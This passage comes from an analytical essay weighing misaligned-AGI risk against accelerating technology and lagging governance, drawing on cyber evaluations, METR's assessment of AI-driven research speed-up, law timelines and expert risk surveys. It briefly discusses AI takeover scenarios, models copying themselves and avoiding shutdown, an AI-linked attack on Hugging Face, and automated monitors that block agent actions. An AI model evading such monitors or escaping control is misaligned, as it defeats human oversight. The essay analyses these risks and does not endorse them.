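Whether institutions can keep up is a separate question. Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to deal with weaknesses in their systems "within hours, not days" and says the necessary tools and standards already exist. If that is right,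 the outcome depends largely on how fast organisations apply them. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Attack rates and repair times in real organisations would test the acceleration account better than another simulation.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies also decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger precautions. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyber abilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra the first at the "Critical" level. OpenAI's 2025 definition of that level includes a model that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI's later result is broadly consistent with that rating.

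Anthropic was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, writing in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. The finding about well-resourced actors is consistent with the novice trial, because a well-funded group can hire people with the practical skills the beginners lacked.

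A move from High to Critical in seven months would be expected if the acceleration picture is right, but it is only slightly less likely if the AGI picture is right. The threshold findings are better evidence of what AI can do than of which danger is greater, because a criminal or a system that had escaped control could use the same cyber abilities. The companies also set the thresholds and judge their own models. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is more convincing than a finding that it has stayed below, because crossing one usually restricts what the company can sell, although the company may also benefit from a reputation for powerful AI.

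## Measurements of how fast AI speeds research and how fast rules follow

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, based on a calculation that people can now partly check. Human research effort was then growing by about 4% a year. They estimated that the research AI could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, because developers were cutting the cost of running a model of a given ability about tenfold a year and increasing the computing power available to run models about 2.5-fold a year.

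AI was still doing too little of the world's research for this growth to change the total much. The forecast is about what happens once AI does as much research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one.

### How much research a century of progress takes

To work out how much extra research such a decade would need, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

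Growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4 because people tend to make the easy discoveries first, which is their explanation for the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

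Making progress ten times as fast immediately would require 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. To maintain that speed, research effort would then have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because discoveries would get harder ten times as quickly. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620, times the original amount.

AI could easily supply that much if the trends held. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger once AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. According to the equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

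However, the equation treats research as pure thinking. Real research also needs laboratories and equipment, and some experiments have to happen one after another, such as drug trials on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the research effort required to 10,000 times the original amount. They expect AI to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could make up for slow fields. (A footnote concedes that this doesn't always work, because an industry can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes very productive.)

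The allowance for experiments is a guess, and a different equation predicts much less progress. In another footnote, which credits Trammell with the idea, progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, as it might if extra researchers soon had little to do but wait for results. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average speed over the ten years is only about seven times the old one, which gives about 70 years of progress. This equation also ignores the growing difficulty of discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear if the equation is right. The forecast therefore depends more on how far extra research effort can replace waiting for experiments than on exactly how fast AI grows.

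### The pace of AI research inside Anthropic

MacAskill and Moorhouse relied partly on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was then doubling about every seven months, and they extrapolated that AI could do many month-long tasks within three to six years.

Progress has been faster than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months and METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take 3.4 doublings, which is about 14 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

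METR says "at least" because it doesn't have enough longer tasks to measure such a model properly, and it considers results above 16 hours unreliable. So since spring 2026, the time horizon has been of little use for telling whether AI progress is speeding up.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company uses a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of this work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

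Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check them. The share of work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose during 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that it did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before because its models were outgrowing its most concrete tests. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about fifteen employees and seeing test scores for unreleased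 models.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, to compare progress since October 2025 with earlier progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports several of the results.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index scores for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
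| The same, across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores for all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

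There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The lower result for all developers suggests that part of the doubling may be specific to Anthropic or to how the index scores its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared rather than a faster trend. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

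Employees reported a far greater effect. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted how badly people judge their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

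METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, and withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

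Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its own safety threshold for a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's policy lets it count expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic based the announcement on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration or when, so it adds little independent support to METR's estimate. However, Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to declare the threshold met too early.

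### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the added progress. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the total if they contributed half of the old progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they contributed two-thirds.

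Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that progress without more experiments would take nine times as much labour. She puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times, then raises her rough estimate to ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

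Cotra notes that this estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain employees reported. The match is weak confirmation, since the employees' figure comes from casual polls and different assumptions could easily have made the estimate 5-fold or 20-fold.

Cotra claims that if the gains compound, as in an intelligence explosion, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

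MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the process can sustain itself, like Yudkowsky's chain reaction, only if, over many rounds, each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. They estimate the chance of this as roughly even, based on studies of past software.

Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't show whether the process will sustain itself, because a one-off improvement in researchers' tools could also raise the pace for a year. The crucial test is whether the pace keeps rising over the next several models without faster growth in computing power. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times and says it has no confidence in the conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an extreme intelligence explosion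 may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Science outside the AI companies

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up because most of it happens on computers and researchers can soon tell from a test score whether an idea worked. The fear of accelerating technology concerns technology in general, and the evidence that AI speeds up research across other fields is much more limited.

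Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on the study, compares what scientists used Claude for with how researchers normally spend their time.

| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of research sessions with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
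| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Relative to the time each task takes, scientists use Claude least for the work that MacAskill and Moorhouse's critics would expect to be the bottleneck. If AI made all data analysis and writing instantaneous, the other 56.4% of the work would remain, and research would go about 1.8 times as fast, far short of a tenfold increase. But better analysis might reduce the number of experiments scientists need, and future systems may be able to run laboratory robots.

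Use is also concentrated in a few fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for about a third of research sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Specialists in AI and machine learning are 1.2% of researchers and account for 15% of those sessions. These figures cover a single company's products and don't measure how much people discover with AI.

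In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied more than 40 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. They also found that research using AI covers a slightly narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI caused the extra papers. Even if AI did cause them, the number of discoveries may not have grown as much as the number of papers.

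So far, AI seems to be speeding up its own development much more than the rest of technology. If that continues, superintelligence could arrive in a world with roughly today's biology and weapons, as people who fear AGI have usually assumed. The evidence so far counts only slightly against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they expect a general acceleration only after AI can replace human researchers.

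### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a sudden transformation is unlikely even if AI methods keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better methods from the slower work of turning them into useful products. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work to benefit fully from them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

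Electricity is also their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around electric power, which took about forty years. Safety concerns can delay the adoption of AI further. An American company's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in internal tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After such failures, hospitals reasonably want more evidence before trusting the next tool.

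Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In an August 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, but the distinction still matters. If they are right, institutions will have decades to respond to most of AI's effects, which weakens the claim in the acceleration picture that governance can't keep up.

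The writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many people started using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Anthropic's figures support a related reply, that an AI company can use a new model for its own research without persuading a hospital or passing a safety review. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

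Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for medicine, law and manufacturing, but it doesn't apply well to the dangers that worry people most. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Attackers also don't need anyone's permission to use AI, and slow adoption could increase the danger if the organisations they attack took years to install better defences.

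### From proposal to force

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists governance frameworks among the systems struggling to keep pace with AI. The dates of the main AI laws are a rough check on this claim.

| Rules | First proposed | Duties apply | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53, on the most advanced models | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
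| New York's RAISE Act, on the most advanced models | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 |

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI's most capable model was GPT-3. The proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. It passed the postponement in about eight months, so European lawmaking can be quick when the main parties agree.

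OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 29 months later in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after that, in September 2026. If a generation of models lasts 13 months, California's law took slightly less than one generation to apply, New York's will have taken 1.7, and the first of the EU's high-risk duties will have taken more than six.

This ratio depends heavily on what counts as a new model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. That is roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, New York's 22 months would span about 16 generations instead of 1.7. A company could also change the ratio by giving its models new version numbers less often.

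The starting date is just as uncertain. California's SB 53 began as a narrower bill and gained its main transparency requirements in July 2025, so it could fairly count as taking six months instead of 12. Counting only laws that passed also leaves out bills that never took effect, such as SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

A law can also remain useful as new models are released. New York's law will apply to future models that meet its definitions, just as a speed limit applies to cars that nobody has designed yet. But a law can pass quickly and still do little. The California and New York laws mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a maximum level of danger, and neither would have forbidden the cyber test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

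### What a better measure would record

Researchers would do better to start with particular dangers and record, for each one, when an AI system first became capable of causing it, when anyone outside the company found out, when a binding rule applied and whether developers obeyed it. They could then count how many known dangers had no adequate rule at any time. As in the model where inventions queue for rules, a growing backlog would support the acceleration picture much better than a long but constant delay would.

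Even the first of these dates can be hard to establish, as Anthropic's threshold shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, the private version of Anthropic's August report contained figures that METR says imply a 1.97-fold acceleration. The public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". On 10 November, 118 days after the July date, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It had finished training at least two more models in between.

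However, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July, so the real delay could be much shorter. Anthropic has also acknowledged to investors that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If a company with all the data recognises acceleration late, a regulator that waits for published results will recognise it even later.

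A better measure would also record whether people can oversee the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to computing instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert human control. These measures are meant to help show whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, and whether oversight keeps pace.

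Anthropic has published a few such figures. In August 2026, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety.

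A single month's figures can't show a trend. If the number of agents doubled and people still looked at 50 cases a week, they would review half as many cases per agent, though better automated monitoring might make up for it. To find out whether it did, Anthropic would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitors missed. CSET observes that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, so outsiders can't yet compare developers' oversight.

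## What surveys and expert estimates say about the share of risk from AI

Many estimates of existential risk cover AI alone. Carlsmith's figure of about 5%, for example, doesn't show whether AI is most of the danger, because he didn't estimate the other risks. Comparing the two accounts requires estimates that divide the total risk by source, and few exist. The best known date from 2020 and 2022, so they show what people believed before ChatGPT.

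### Ord's table

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that various sources would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Source | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
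| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up 60% of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the AI estimate were off by that much, AI's share of the sum of his estimates for individual risks could range from 27% to 77%.

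The AI row most closely matches the AGI picture. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks most closely match the acceleration picture, and together they total 8.7%, nearly as much as AI. Someone who accepts Ord's numbers can therefore call AI the largest single risk and still think other future technologies combined are almost as dangerous. But Ord divided the risk by source rather than speed, so an engineered pandemic supports the acceleration picture only if better or faster governance could have prevented it.

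*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear what Ord included under "unaligned AI". He mostly describes a system seizing control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI. If he left these out, his table understates the risk from AI. If he included them, part of the risk in the AI row would remain even if every AI system obeyed its operators.

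*Critical Review of The Precipice* disputes the 1 in 6 total, which it considers one of the book's most important claims. Ord's table is one person's judgement, so it is worth comparing with a larger group's estimates.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, including 32 in AI, and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurately forecasting events up to two years ahead. Over four stages, the participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts.

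Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports some evidence that people who are good at this also make better short-range forecasts, but says it is unclear whether they forecast distant events better too. Participants who were better at predicting others' answers generally gave lower estimates of risk.

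The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table combines Hadshar's medians for AI with the all-cause medians in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The last column divides the AI median by the all-cause median.

| Outcome by 2100 | Group | From AI | From all causes | AI's apparent share |
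|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 9% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | Experts | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| Extinction | Experts | 3% | 6% | 50% |

These shares are much less reliable than they look, because the experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists, while their all-cause figures come from experts in several fields. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that experts in other fields put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%. Using that figure would reduce AI's apparent share from a half to a third.

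Dividing one median by another can also give a share that no forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 0.1%, 1% and 4%, and the risk from all causes at 2%, 1.1% and 5%, in the same order. The medians are 1% and 2%, which suggests that AI accounts for half the risk. But the forecasters' individual estimates put AI's share at 5%, 91% and 80%, with a median of 80%.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for total extinction risk. AI accounts for 81% of the risk from these causes but 38% of the total. The institute asked about the total separately, so the gap may represent other dangers, including technologies nobody has thought of yet. It may also be a statistical artifact, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

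AI's rank also depends on how bad the outcome is. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The tournament's definitions of catastrophe and extinction both exclude a permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment that most people survive, so its estimates don't cover every kind of existential risk.

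### Who answered, and how the question was put

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to join such a strange project may also be more likely to take strange risks seriously.

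This probably affects the total more than AI's share of it. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, and general alarm partly cancels out when one estimate is divided by another.

The format of the question is a more serious problem. When the institute surveyed the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than if they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected. Even a much smaller effect could change AI's share of the total risk if it mainly lowered estimates for the less familiar risks.

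The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked forecasts on 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their record gives no strong reason to prefer either group's view of AI.

Estimates of AI's share of the risk have also risen since the tournament. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate how likely each of several causes is to be responsible if a global catastrophe happens. According to Mandel, the figure for AI was between 20% and 30% from September 2019 to September 2022, but had risen to 41% by July 2023. The figure for nuclear war changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine. The other July estimates were 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate and 3% for nanotechnology. The five estimates can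 add up to more than 100% (here, 109%) because different people answered each question and one catastrophe can have more than one cause.

### Which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers expect

Even a reliable figure for AI's share wouldn't show which account is right, because "AI" covers both systems that disobey and systems that help people do harm. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) addressed this by asking researchers in AI safety and governance to divide AI risk among scenarios such as takeover, misuse and war. The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied.

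This division comes much closer to the first test question. If every AI system did what its operators wanted, no misaligned system would take over, but people could still misuse AI, and generals could still use obedient AI in a war. However, the survey covered only existential risk from AI, so it can't show how AI compares with other technologies.

One of the survey's authors acknowledged on LessWrong that its scenarios may overlap and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". When a reader asked whether one question combined the risks of using AI too much and using it too little, the author confirmed that it did, because in both cases people could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. By that definition, a natural plague that better AI could have stopped would count as an AI risk.

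Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites an earlier survey in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. Clarke and colleagues surveyed people at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried.

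### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

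The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about whether people would develop lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power in harmful ways. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the strongest questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant evidence, but investigators found no plan to escape permanently, so sceptics could reasonably remain unconvinced.

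Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. If the sceptics are right, people have centuries to adapt, which weakens the acceleration account and makes an early AI takeover less likely.

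The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%. The two groups agree much more closely here, partly because the question covers more outcomes and a longer period. Both figures combine the risk from AI that disobeys with the risk from AI that people use badly.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

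More recent surveys cover AI in more detail, but none seems to include a question on how experts would divide existential risk between the two accounts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and chose the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (chosen by 26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

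If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top concern was only about twice as popular as expected by chance. The leading concerns fit the acceleration account fairly well, because people can use obedient AI to attack enemies, concentrate power or spread propaganda. But the experts were choosing risks that might cause harm within about five years, which may not be the ones they thought most likely to end humanity's prospects. Every option was an AI risk, so the results can't show how AI compares with other sources of risk.

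*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk. One said people think it comes from rogue AI, and "not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another was more worried about unethical corporations than about evil AI. These were selected written answers, so they show that some experts reject the AGI account's emphasis on rogue AI, but not how many do.

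### Counting a catastrophe with several causes

Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus that kills nearly everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) would count this as an AI risk, under accident and misuse rather than AI with goals of its own. In Ord's table, it could just as easily count as an engineered pandemic. Hadshar reports that tournament teams discussed pathogens and nuclear war as ways AI could cause a catastrophe, although the institute also asked about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens separately.

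The same overlap exists when AI acts on its own. A team described in Scientific American studied how AI might cause human extinction. It concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, but that AI could perhaps spread a combination of pathogens designed to kill almost everyone. That catastrophe could be classified as either an AI risk or a pandemic risk, since AI would start it and disease would kill people.

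AI's share of the total risk can depend on how risks are categorized, even when everyone agrees on how likely each one is. For example, a 10% total risk might consist of 4% from AI takeover, 3% from pandemics designed with AI's help, 2% from other pandemics and 1% from everything else. AI's share is 40% if AI-assisted pandemics count as biological risk and 70% if they count as AI risk. If they count as both, the categories add up to 13% instead of 10%.

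A skilled attacker might use AI for work they could have done anyway, so AI's involvement in a catastrophe doesn't show that AI was necessary for it. The laboratory trial with novices illustrates that people can use AI without benefiting from it. As scientists come to use AI for nearly everything, almost any disaster involving new technology will involve AI. AI's apparent share of the risk could then approach 100% even if the world became no more dangerous.

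A broad definition of AI risk can include the whole problem of accelerating technology. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI experts, counts destructive competition intensified by AI among its AI risk scenarios. Such competition could occur even with perfectly obedient systems, so someone who believes that institutions are failing to keep up with technology might still give a very high estimate of "AI risk".

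### Questions that would separate the two accounts

A survey could avoid these arguments about headings by asking how the risk would change in different circumstances. It would define an existential catastrophe and AGI, then ask each person for the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 in four cases:

1. The world develops as you expect.
2. From today, every AI system does what its operators want, whether their intentions are good or bad.
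3. Nobody builds AGI, but other technology, including AI short of AGI, keeps advancing.
4. Both the second and third conditions hold.

Suppose someone answers 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%. The fourth answer, 3%, is the risk that requires neither disobedient AI nor AGI, as in the acceleration picture. Another 3% (6 − 3) comes from obedient AGI, such as one controlled by a dictator. Faulty AI short of AGI accounts for 1% (4 − 3). The remaining 3% (10 − 3 − 3 − 1) requires both AGI and disobedience, as in the AGI picture. This person would give equal weight to the two accounts and to the danger from obedient AGI.

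With these four cases, nobody would have to classify an AI-assisted pandemic as either an AI risk or a biological one. If a terrorist could make the virus with an obedient chatbot short of AGI, the danger would remain in all four cases. If only an obedient AGI could design the virus, the danger would remain in the second case but not in the third or fourth.

The subtraction works only if each change removes some dangers without creating or preventing others. Someone who expects AGI to protect people from engineered viruses might give a higher risk without AGI. A survey should allow that answer and ask for the reason, which would reveal an important belief about what AGI is for. The institute's follow-up to the tournament doesn't allow this comparison, because it asked how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070 but not how likely it would be if AGI never came.

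A fifth question could test whether speed itself is the problem. It could ask how large the risk would be if the same inventions arrived in the same order over twice as many years, while laws and institutions changed at their present pace. The period would have to end when the last invention arrived rather than in 2100, because a fixed date would make slower progress look safer by leaving out the later inventions. Respondents would also need to allow for the extra years of exposure to existing dangers, such as nuclear war.

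Researchers should calculate each participant's shares before taking medians. They could also ask half the participants for percentages and half for odds, to see how much the answers depend on the format.

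## What each account implies for priorities

Priorities depend on more than how much risk comes from each source. Most of the usual proposals would help at least a little under either account, but a few seem wise under one and wasteful or even harmful under the other.

### Six actions compared

In this table, frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. The verdicts are inferences from each account's premises, so individual supporters may disagree with them.

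| Action | If the AGI picture is right | If the acceleration picture is right | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | The most important work | Useful if aligned AI helps people govern technology, harmful if it mainly brings powerful AI sooner | May reverse |
| Limits on frontier AI alone | Remove the main danger while they hold | Slow the strongest accelerator but leave other dangers | Agree, with different weight |
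| Slowing all technology | A very costly way to delay one invention | Helpful if safeguards keep improving meanwhile | Often reverse |
| Protective technologies, such as disease surveillance | Close off a few of a hostile AI's options | Among the most important work | Agree, with different weight |
| Stronger institutions | Necessary for enforcing limits | Among the most important work | Agree |
| AI tools for public decisions | Good if modest, dangerous if officials rely on AI they can't trust | Help institutions keep up | Agree on modest tools, may reverse on powerful ones |

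Stronger institutions are the closest thing to a priority that both accounts share. A limit on AGI would do little unless inspectors can find out who is training what, and governments need faster procedures for new technologies whether or not AGI arrives. But officials will often have to judge harms that nobody can yet measure. Nielsen suggests taxing AI systems for the harm they do to third parties, and admits that setting the rate would be very difficult. Even for carbon, where emissions are easy to count, the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations put the damage per tonne at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200 respectively.

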